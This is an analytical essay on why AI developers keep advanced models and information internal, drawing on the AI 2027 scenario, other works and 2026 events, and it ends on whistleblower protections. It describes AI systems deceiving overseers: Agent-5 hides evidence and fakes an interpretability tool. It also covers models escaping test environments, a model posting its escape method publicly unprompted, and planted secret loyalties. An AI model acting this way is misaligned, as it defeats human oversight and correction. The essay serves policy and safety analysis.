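The story's release lags are not especially long. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March and sells a weaker version in July, and the public hears of Agent-4 about a month after it appears. GPT-4 stayed internal for longer, but more happens during the lags in the story.

*AI 2027* measures this with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week with AI help brings as much progress as a week and a half without it. Multiplying the length of a delay by the multiplier gives the amount of work the delay hides, in weeks of unaided work. The table shows this for a six-week delay, the time between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement.

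| Point in the story | Progress multiplier | Unaided work hidden by six weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 9 weeks |
| January 2027 | 3 | 18 weeks |
| March 2027 | 4 | 24 weeks |
| June 2027 | 10 | 60 weeks |
| August 2027 | 25 | 150 weeks |
| September 2027 | 50 | 300 weeks |

By September, a delay that was tolerable in early 2026 hides nearly six years of research, so quarterly reports to a regulator would be far out of date.

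These figures overstate the effect for two reasons, according to the scenario's own explanation of the multiplier. First, better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. Second, research runs into diminishing returns. If human researchers would have hit a limit after five to ten years, researchers working 100 times faster would hit it within weeks. The lead would then stop growing, at least until somebody found a new approach. Even if the September figure is halved, a six-week delay would hide almost three years of progress.

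### Two endings and one committee

After the leak, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives, and tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control but that the government has now established oversight. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, China's leading company, is only two months behind. The story then splits into two versions.

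The first ending, in which the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, begins when the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than follow the company's rules. Agent-5 now keeps the restricted group uninformed. It works out what evidence would make the committee stop it and makes sure that such evidence never appears. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which works in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee still has privileged access and receives reports, but the system it is supposed to check helps produce them.

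In the second ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project, which multiplies its expertise by five. The larger team separates copies of Agent-4 so that they cannot coordinate, asks each one about its earlier research and catches them in contradictory lies. This gives the company enough evidence to shut the model down. Admitting outside experts probably affects the outcome more than the newspaper story, since the public hears of Agent-4 in both endings.

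This ending is happier but not very open. The President merges the leading American AI projects into OpenBrain, and the committee grows to between ten and twenty people, about half of them technology executives. A few insiders consider making the AIs secretly loyal to them. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because the new models reason in readable English, which makes such a loyalty harder to hide. The members also agree that all of them, along with their staff and AI assistants, may read the records of every member's conversations with the models, so no member can get an AI's help in plotting against the others without leaving evidence.

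People outside the committee get no such access. During the 2028 election campaign, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He mentions a committee of experts without giving details, and most of the public accepts this. The public also uses a version of the AI that has undisclosed instructions to improve people's opinions of AI. The peace treaty with China that voters celebrate is a decoy for a separate bargain between the two countries' AIs. The White House knows about that bargain.

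An appendix explains why this arrangement can't last. Cheap and capable AI would normally help citizens find out how much power the committee has, and citizens would then demand that power back. The committee would have to give up its power or use the AIs to keep it, perhaps by denying the public access to honest AIs. Members who favour democracy could alert Congress or the press. The authors think either outcome is plausible, and expect that by 2030 the members would know which had occurred even if outsiders did not. They stress that they are not recommending either ending.

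### Other ways to hide a lead

Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a more complete secret. A group inside a company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus that is good at improving AI systems, including itself, and hides it from everyone else. The team first earns money by having Prometheus do small online tasks that people are normally paid to do. It then moves on to films and new inventions, which it sells through a network of front companies, and later gains influence through news media and politics. The public enjoys the products without knowing who or what made them, and by the end the team in effect runs the world.

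OpenBrain uses its secret model to speed up research, while the Omega Team uses its own to make money and gain influence. The team also has no need to release even a weaker version of its model, because it sells what the model makes. This idea is still current. The November Axios article describes a similar proposal, in which companies would sell only products built with their strongest models, though everybody would know they were doing so. Outsiders also learn nothing about the Omega Team's model from its films, whereas they can learn something about OpenAI's unreleased models from the proofs it has credited to them.

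Stix and colleagues argue in general terms that a company that uses AI to automate its research gets further ahead, which gives it more reason to do so again and less reason to help competitors by releasing its best systems. Some systems may therefore only ever be used inside the company. The company hides its abilities mainly from competitors, but regulators and the public lose sight of them too. It gains a growing economic lead and possibly power that nobody has noticed. Stix and colleagues warn that democratic institutions could then break down, gradually or abruptly. In one of their examples, an employee tells a model to always serve his interests, which shows on a small scale how private access could become private power. They add that many of their concerns would remain if the government took over a company or merged with it, and the committee in *AI 2027*'s happier ending illustrates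 why.

In another scenario from writers on AI risk, a company also keeps its government uninformed, for fear of being slowed down or nationalised. A handful of scientists would direct thousands of AI systems doing research. The company would move displaced human researchers to other teams so that nobody noticed a wave of departures. It would also use AI to monitor staff computers for leaks. AI workers would make the secret easier to keep, since they can't talk to friends outside work, and the company can monitor everything they write and erase their memories. The company would gain a few months without interference. The outcome is open, but outsiders would miss the most important decisions and might face a far stronger AI with no time to prepare.

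Secrecy is difficult in this version because the company needs investors and enormous data centres that satellites can photograph, and because foreign spies will be interested in it. None of these obstacles makes secrecy impossible. Weaker public models can bring in money, and a data centre looks much the same from above whether it serves customers or internal researchers. But if only one or two companies are capable of such a project, governments know where to look. A secret kept from the whole government therefore seems less likely than one shared with a few officials, who can offer protection in return.

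The accounts agree on three points. AI takes over work that used to require many people, so fewer people need to know. Outsiders see a weaker model or a finished product and can't infer from it what the company has. The lead grows because the company uses AI to improve AI. However, this agreement is not independent confirmation, because Stix and colleagues cite the forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, and these writers share many assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself.

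Other features are plot choices. The Omega Team's AI mostly does what it is told, while Agent-4 does not. The leak comes at the last moment when it could still matter, and in both endings a single changed vote would have tied the committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no memo to leak.

### Objections to the plot

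The most serious doubt about AI 2027 is whether AI speeds up research as much as the scenario assumes. If the speedup is small, a company that hides its best model for six months has a head start of little more than six months. Critics have argued that the benefits of coding assistants so far are modest and hard to measure, and that researchers mostly wait for experiments rather than for code. AI 2027 accepts much of the second point. Its Agent-3 workforce equals 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster, yet because of such bottlenecks it makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, a figure the scenario calls an uncertain best guess. Everything the scenario says about secrecy after March 2027 depends on that multiplier continuing to rise.

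Competition is another difficulty. OpenBrain starts with a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. A company with a closer competitor would find it harder to keep a model secret, because the competitor might release something just as good. The story includes some of this pressure. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after others have matched its previous model, and Agent-3-mini after others have caught up with its January coder. In both cases competition, rather than regulation, leads OpenBrain to release a stronger model than the public had before, though not its strongest.

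Some critics also complain that the race with China overshadows the rest of the story, so readers treat it as an argument for beating China and overlook the small group that ends up in control. Vice President JD Vance's 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat gives this complaint some support. Vance said he had read the story. When asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The committee members who vote to keep using Agent-4 make almost the same argument.

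AI 2027 describes itself as a prediction, not a recommendation, and two of its appendices cover how a few people might seize power or keep it. The appendices are clear, but a reader who follows only the main story could easily miss them. The plot is a better reply to anyone who thinks the race with China justifies the secrecy, because for most of the year OpenBrain's secrecy works better against Congress than against China. China steals Agent-2 in February and hears about the designs for Agent-3 and Agent-4 by August. Congress, which might have imposed some limits, learns of Agent-4 from a newspaper in October.

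### The scenario and the events of 2026

Mythos Preview is the closest real counterpart to Agent-2. Both are very good at hacking, and both developers gave danger as the reason for withholding the model from the public. *AI 2027* treats withholding a dangerous model and saying nothing about it almost as one decision, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and still published a long system card describing the model's abilities and some of its misbehaviour. Only the restricted group could have read such a document about Agent-2.

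Many more people also knew in reality. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely, and outside partners had it within weeks. The first leak came from an unsecured data store rather than from a frightened employee. OpenAI and Anthropic both had strong unreleased models, so there was no single leader. Britain was not entirely uninformed, since its AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, which the general public could not use. We can't tell from this whether the institute has seen models that nobody outside their developers can use, which are the ones covered by the scenario's narrow definition.

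Other parts of the story look more accurate. OpenBrain briefs the executive branch first and finds it most interested in hacking. Similarly, Anthropic privately warned senior officials about cyberattacks in March 2026. The story's safety team pays less attention to misuse once it knows that Agent-3 will stay internal. Anthropic's contractors used models for eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The causes may differ, but in both cases people inside the company worked without protections that the public version would have had.

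The scenario's predictions were least accurate on escapes. Kokotajlo and colleagues doubted that a misaligned AI would try to leave its data centre, since it could gain more by staying and winning its developer's trust. They also listed reasons they might be wrong, including that an AI has more freedom to act outside. In 2026 several models got out of their test environments, although they seem to have been seeking a better result on a task or information about a test rather than their own survival. Agent-4 is also far more capable than any of them, and a model that could plan so far ahead might be more patient. Hugging Face could report the break-in it suffered, but Agent-4's sabotage happens entirely inside OpenBrain, so there is no outside victim to report it.

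The Axios article of November 2026 resembles the story's leak in October 2027, including the claim that secret models are hard to control, but its evidence was weaker. In the story, the newspaper has an internal memo and can cite test results, and Congress quickly demands testimony from executives and researchers. Axios relied on more than two dozen unnamed people, and the companies could respond to their descriptions in general terms. Some members of Congress demanded action, but they had no memo to ask the companies about.

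## Why developers keep models and information to themselves

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds both its model Agent-2 and information about it. Real developers often withhold only the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a code-writing tool, only on its own platforms Instagram and Facebook, and then described it in an academic paper.

Some companies have kept both a model and information about it to themselves. According to a 2023 article cited by Stix and colleagues, an Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Outsiders therefore learned of the model only after one that capable was no longer remarkable.

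Developers and their defenders give six main reasons for secrecy. Most are much stronger reasons for withholding a model than for withholding information about it.

| Reason | Withhold the model? | Withhold information? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster research inside the company | Only if computing power is short | No |
| Staying ahead of rivals | Yes | Yes, mainly about methods |
| Preventing misuse | Yes, or limit who can use it | Only details that would help an attacker |
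| Preventing theft | Barely | A little, about the model's existence and security |
| Unmet safety standards | Yes, and perhaps from staff too | No |
| Government requests | Depends on the request | Depends on the request |

### Research and rivals

A company with a model that is good at AI research can sell access to it, use it to develop the next model, or do both, since it can run as many copies as its chips allow. It has to choose only when chips run short, because a chip that is answering customers' questions can't run experiments at the same time. Stix and colleagues think the income from sales could come to look small next to the gains from using the model internally, because a company might go from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Even a company that is short of chips could tell the public about the model without giving any up.

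Anthropic's Model 2 may be an example. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests several good reasons for not releasing it: Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work, it may be too dangerous, or its release may help other companies catch up. Anthropic has said only that Model 2 was an exploratory version, so outsiders can't tell which of these reasons mattered.

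Anthropic's research plans are clearer from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The prospectus also warns, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, that this use of AI may improve models' capabilities faster than the company can develop safety measures for them. A company that believes both has a strong motive to give its own researchers access to its best model before anyone else.

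Rivalry is the only listed reason that clearly supports withholding both models and information. A competitor with access to a model can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and keeping the model off the market prevents this. Information about a model can also help competitors by showing them what is possible and giving them a reason to hurry. Stix and colleagues describe silence as a way for the leading company to slow the race selectively.

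Companies often send such signals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicised mathematical proofs from models that nobody else can use, which shows every competitor what to aim for. Presumably they think the fame is worth it. They say far less about how they trained those models. Rivalry is therefore a good explanation for secrecy about methods but a poor reason to keep quiet about accidents, because a competitor gains very little from learning that a model tried to use computing resources that belonged to other employees.

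### Misuse and theft

A company that fears misuse has good reason to limit who can use a model, but it usually also has reason to talk about the model publicly. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software so that they could repair flaws before similarly capable models became available to everyone. It also set aside $100 million in credits for this work. Its published warning served the same purpose, because people who maintain software can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. Anthropic needed to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but these are a small part of the information about a model.

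Understanding AI compares the decision with OpenAI's in 2019, when the company first released only a weaker version of its GPT-2 model because it feared the full one would be used to produce convincing false text on a large scale. That fear turned out to be overblown, which outsiders could see partly because stronger text generators later became public. If a company never releases the model it calls dangerous, outsiders have a much harder time judging whether the danger was real or an excuse to keep an advantage.

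Theft is a weaker reason to withhold a model. Customers of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic send requests to models over the internet and never receive those models' weights, so a thief has to break into the company whether or not the model is on sale. Hiding the model's existence gives little protection, and probably none against a foreign intelligence service that already watches the company. The threat of theft does justify secrecy about where the weights are and how the company guards them, and the public does not need to know either.

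### When a model fails the company's own standards

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. That is a good reason not to sell a model, but it also casts doubt on letting staff keep using one, particularly if they give it broader permissions than a customer would.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anyone who wants to keep the strongest models internal for safety reasons has to explain why a model too dangerous for customers is safe enough for the people who build its successor.

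Before any customer had Mythos Preview, an early snapshot of the model took actions outside the company that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers had asked it to try to escape from a secure test environment and send a message to Sam Bowman, one of the company's safety researchers. Bowman received an email from the model, but it had also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview gets round restrictions very rarely, and less often than earlier models.

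Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes catastrophic harm from external use, in a heading, as "unlikely compared with internal usage". This refers to harm from misalignment (goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend) where the misalignment is already known or appears only in some situations. Axios noted that the report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

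Safety is therefore a strong reason to keep a model from the public when the danger is that criminals will use it to break into computers, since most of the potential culprits won't have access to it. It is a weak reason when the danger is that the model will act against its developer's wishes. Most of that risk may remain unless the company also restricts what staff do with the model, as OpenAI did when it paused internal use of its long-running model.

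On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Both measures slow work inside the company, which a rule about public releases would not affect.

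When a model fails a safety standard, regulators and other developers need to know. A company may want to hide the failure for fear of embarrassment or public anger, but protecting the company doesn't justify secrecy.

### The White House request to limit GPT-5.6

Governments can also ask a developer to hold a model back. In June 2026 two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

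OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. It expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied because it thought this was the best route to a general release within weeks. However, it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack.

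Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic earlier in June to restrict foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and later lifted the order. Anthropic had responded by withdrawing both models. OpenAI's choice came soon after this order, so it was probably not entirely voluntary.

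The rules were also unclear. President Trump had signed an executive order that month asking companies to offer the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models, but agencies had not yet set up the process. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold reports that companies were confused about which agency was in charge. She quotes Brad Carson, the head of a political group that supports AI safety, who called the government's handling of Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

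OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, only 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The company had published a system card and a set of test results on the first day of the preview, so basic facts about the model were public before most people could use it.

Another request, in September, could do more to keep outsiders uninformed. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The government cited security on both occasions, but delaying testers' access deprives everybody of an independent check, rather than mainly depriving customers of a product.

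### The pressure to release

Companies release models mainly to earn money from customers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. It has also signed agreements, some of them conditional, for up to $807 billion of computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade. A company can't pay bills of that size without releasing some of its models.

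Anthropic can afford to keep some models to itself, though. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised. It also doesn't need to sell its best model as long as the one it sells is good enough, so Fable 5 can bring in money while Model 2 stays inside the company. A company that needs revenue has to release something, but not necessarily everything it has.

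Investors add to the pressure to release models. Anthropic went public in November in the largest share offering in history, and its new shareholders will expect growth. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which here would mean releasing a model too early. But investors also want to know about risks before they buy. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, which it might otherwise have kept secret.

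A company that holds a model back may lose customers to another American developer or to the increasingly capable Chinese models that anyone can download, but releasing the model lets competitors study it. Companies usually compromise by releasing a model slightly better than their competitors' and keeping a stronger one for research.

Companies also learn from their users. OpenAI said that the GPT-5.6 preview would test whether its safeguards stopped misuse while letting legitimate users get normal work done. OpenAI's staff couldn't fully test this themselves, because they are a small and unusual group of users. Stix and colleagues add that a company has less incentive to make a model reliable when only colleagues will use it.

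Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case of withholding models, since its only planned product is an AI far more capable than any human. Under that plan, the company has no launch dates to meet and gives competitors no product to copy. It also gets no feedback from the public, who would first encounter its work as the most powerful system it has ever built. But the company could publish test results for every intermediate model without selling any of them, so the plan doesn't require it to keep information secret.

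### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, made the best-known case against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train one before 2030.

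He guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a new ability's first appearance inside a company and its announcement. He expects leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, while they use it to build even stronger systems, because they will fear that the public will turn against them, that competitors will speed up, and that the government might shut them down. He compares them with the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who built the first atomic bombs and hid the work from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. AGI would also make the secret easier to keep, since the work would need fewer people.

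Kokotajlo expects the company to brief the White House, as OpenBrain does, even if its leaders have bad intentions. A President who has already agreed to help protect the project is more likely to see an employee who speaks out as a traitor than to shut the project down. The President also lacks the expertise to judge whether the system is safe, and will hesitate to bring in many outside experts because each could leak information.

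A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The second group would also settle questions such as whether the AI should obey the company or the government if the two disagreed. Kokotajlo believes this would most likely end in a loss of control. Some alignment failures leave the AI willing to be corrected, but others lead it to hide the problem, and a single failure of that kind could be catastrophic. He contrasts this with SpaceX, whose engineers understand the physics of their rockets well and still see them blow up, but can examine the wreckage and try again. The developers of an AI that hides its faults might never learn that they needed to try again. The people in charge would also be motivated to believe that they hadn't taken any huge risks.

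Kokotajlo gives rough probabilities for different kinds of failure, but his labels don't match his list and the numbers add up to 95%. His argument doesn't depend on these probabilities, only on the claim that a small, hurried and biased group will miss things that a larger one would catch, which is plausible for almost any difficult technical question.

The other half of the argument assumes that the group succeeds and the AI follows instructions. The same few people could then tell it to help them take over the US government. Kokotajlo hopes they would share their power instead, but he also describes a smaller temptation. They might worry about being tried for earlier reckless decisions and ask the AI, an extraordinarily good adviser, how to avoid it. This is perhaps the most convincing part of the essay, because even people with no plan to rule anyone would want to stay out of prison.

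Kokotajlo used to think that openness was more dangerous than secrecy, because it would intensify the race and whoever cut corners would win. He changed his mind because he now believes that competitors will race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project, he points out, kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He recommends a compromise in which the public knows what the strongest systems can do, at least 10,000 outside researchers can study them under monitoring, and the weights stay secured. He says he isn't confident about any of this, especially the specific policies.

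### What his critics replied

The strongest objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's post is that other American companies would learn things from openness that they don't already know, because they probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published scores and employees' remarks could show competitors which research direction works and help them raise money, and access to the model would let them copy some of its abilities.

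Kokotajlo's post answers this only in part. His point about spies applies to China, while the objection is about companies in the same country. Even if competitors are already racing as hard as they can, as he claims, they would get there sooner if they knew which method to use. Another commenter defended him better, arguing that the people who matter in the industry, including investors, probably know roughly what is happening already, while the public and politicians can dismiss the same rumours as hype. If that is right, disclosure would inform outsiders much more than competitors. The critic accepted that transparency would probably increase spending on safety overall, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce it, for instance by shifting attention to legal or economic worries.

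There was a similar disagreement about misuse. The critic noted that companies don't even give academics access to models that lack refusals, so giving 10,000 researchers access seems optimistic. One suggestion was to limit each researcher's use and have people, helped by AI, check about one in a thousand conversations. That seems workable for most research, but less so for studies of biological weapons, where a single conversation could do harm.

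A more pessimistic commenter objected to the part about power. He argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman AI holds the power, whether or not the public knows about it. If the developers tell the President, the power passes to the President. If they tell everyone, the government may take control, or a flawed vote may produce almost random results, because there is no reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects publicity alone to keep power dispersed, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo's weaker claim that a takeover becomes less likely when more people know what is going on.

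### Which kinds of openness help

Much of this dispute comes from treating openness as one thing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in the short and long run. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities worried him more, because it could make the race between developers so close that none could win while using a safety method that took extra time or made its AI less capable.

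Kokotajlo's compromise fits this analysis fairly well. Bostrom would probably welcome a published argument for why a system is safe, and both want to keep the most dangerous technical material closed. They differ mainly on capabilities, which Kokotajlo wants to disclose and Bostrom was unsure about. Whether to disclose them depends on how much competitors could learn from a list of test scores. Companies that advertise proofs produced by their unreleased models evidently don't think such disclosure hurts them much.

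Bostrom's concern still matters in practice. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had to publish a training method that saved its competitors six weeks, they would gain as much on it as they did from the delay. A report that one of its models had broken out of a test would set it back far less, and might persuade a competitor to delay as well.

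## What staff know and what they can say

When a company keeps quiet about an internal model, its staff are the most likely to know what outsiders don't. How well they act as a check on the company depends on how many see enough to become worried and what happens to those who speak up.

### Who gets to use the model

Stix and colleagues distinguish three groups that might have privileged access: the whole company, selected teams, or a few individuals such as the company's leaders. The table shows who could notice a problem in each case.

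| Who has access | Who could notice a problem | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | Staff from every field, perhaps including contractors | Almost nobody inside |
| Selected teams | People chosen for expertise, seniority or security clearance | Most staff, possibly including the safety team |
| A few leaders | The leaders, and whoever runs the computers for them | Nearly all staff, possibly including the board |

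If everyone at the company can use a model, a biologist may notice that it can provide too much information about viruses, and a security engineer may notice that it keeps testing its permissions. Limiting access to selected teams lowers the risk of misuse, but fewer people can question what the model is for. If only leaders have access and the company has strong non-disclosure agreements, Stix and colleagues expect little or no meaningful oversight.

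In the widest version of leaders-only access, the chief executive, senior managers and board all use the model. In a narrower version the board has no access, and in the narrowest only the chief executive uses the model. A board is supposed to supervise the chief executive and replace one who abuses the job. It can't do this well if everything it knows about the company's best model comes from the chief executive.

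Safety staff are not guaranteed access to a model used inside the company. The company might give access only to the team that built the model, or also to the people who develop its safeguards. Even a safety team that tested the model thoroughly in January may not know how the company's leaders are using it in June.

That last problem exists under all three arrangements, because using a model doesn't show someone how other people use it. An engineer with full access sees her own sessions and perhaps her team's, but not the chief executive's. With wide access, staff are therefore much more likely to learn what a model can do than what its most powerful users ask it to do, because finding out about those requests requires reading the logs.

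In a small public example, the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, reportedly at one point included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Stix and colleagues cite the reports, which an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed. Grok was a public product, so its users could discover the instruction and complain. With an internal model, only colleagues with access to that copy of the prompt could have done so. Staff at some companies can apparently also retrain a model to make their own versions, which are hard for anyone else to track.

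### Compartments and the case for them

Companies can further limit what staff know by telling them only what they need for their part of a project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened such rules after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. The aim was to prevent industrial espionage, but the effect on other colleagues was the same as if OpenAI had wanted to keep them uninformed. Companies publish very little about how they restrict information internally, so it is hard to say how common such strict limits are.

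The security case for compartments is strong. An employee with broad access could steal a model's weights, misuse the model or tamper with the training of its successor. Stix and colleagues describe an employee who subtly changes the training data so that each later model stays loyal to him. Restricting who can alter that data reduces the number of people who could do this. Twenty companies have signed international commitments that include protecting unreleased weights against insiders. Although Stix and colleagues worry about small groups with too much power, they also recommend tiers of access based on need and possibly on security clearance.

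A compartment that stops an engineer from planting a secret loyalty in a model also makes it harder to catch a chief executive who orders one. A company can address this by separating permission to change a model from permission to know about it. For example, it could let ten people alter the training data and let a much larger group, including safety staff and directors, read a record of every change. Some of those records would contain valuable secrets, which would be more likely to leak if more people could read them. Still, a thief gains far more from a copy of the weights than from learning that a model exists and that three executives use it every day.

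### Fewer colleagues

AI can reduce the number of witnesses even if the company imposes no new restrictions. Stix and colleagues describe three stages of internal use. At first, staff ask the model for help with ordinary tasks. Then they hand it part of their work and use what it produces. Finally, the model works independently, as a colleague would, and may replace whole teams, or even most of the organisation.

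When an engineer has to approve code written by a model, the engineer can ask what the code is for. If models write code faster than people can read it, a company may let them add it to its systems directly, without anyone having to ask about its purpose. People could also become less involved in safety work. Google DeepMind, in a passage Stix and colleagues quote, anticipates a time when AI performs "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety".

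An AI worker leaves records, often better ones than a person would, but they are useful only if someone independent of the people giving the orders can read them. Stix and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems could be an internal model's only users. No employee would then come across a suspicious instruction during normal work.

### Exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Staff who notice something may have signed away the right to talk about it. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal the company's private information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if they rely only on public facts.

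When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to decide whether to sign such an agreement, which would have bound him for life. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that by refusing, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, point out that the law had offered Kokotajlo very little help.

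The agreement had also been hard for outsiders to discover, because the people who signed it could not criticise it. Its withdrawal removed the threat at OpenAI, but other developers could still write similar terms, and OpenAI could still enforce ordinary confidentiality.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, some anonymously. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use to them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were still legal.

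The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that staff should use this channel first once it existed. Until then, they wanted companies not to punish employees who took their concerns to the public, even if this meant revealing some confidential information.

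OpenAI replied that staff already had an anonymous hotline, question-and-answer sessions with the board, and a Safety and Security Committee that included directors. These channels were all inside the company, and the letter was about what to do when the company itself was the problem. A hotline can still deal with a careless manager. OpenAI also said that leaks could help malicious actors, and mentioned countries trying to overtake the United States in AI. That is a reasonable concern for some leaks, such as a training method that could help a foreign government.

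Staff also risk dismissal, and may fear it even when the reason for a particular dismissal is disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company, because employees who expect to lose their jobs may also expect that they couldn't prove why.

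### Which reports the law protects

By December 2026 California had a law written for AI whistleblowers, Congress was still considering one, and the European Union had extended its general whistleblower rules to AI. The table compares them.

| | California: SB 53 and the Labor Code | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU: Whistleblower Directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Pending | In force |
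| Who can report | Any employee, for broken laws; only certain safety-related staff, for catastrophic risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and board members |
| Which concerns qualify | Broken laws; catastrophic risks | Broken federal laws; security lapses; failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
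| Who can receive a report | Public authorities; managers; colleagues able to investigate | Regulators; law enforcement; any member of Congress; managers; colleagues able to investigate | The employer; public authorities; the public as a last resort |

California's general law already protected employees who reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of the law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers to disclose certain incidents and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so any employee can now report a company that breaks these rules too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this the first time that employees have had protection for correcting what companies say about their safety frameworks. However, they can make these corrections only to the authorities, not in public.

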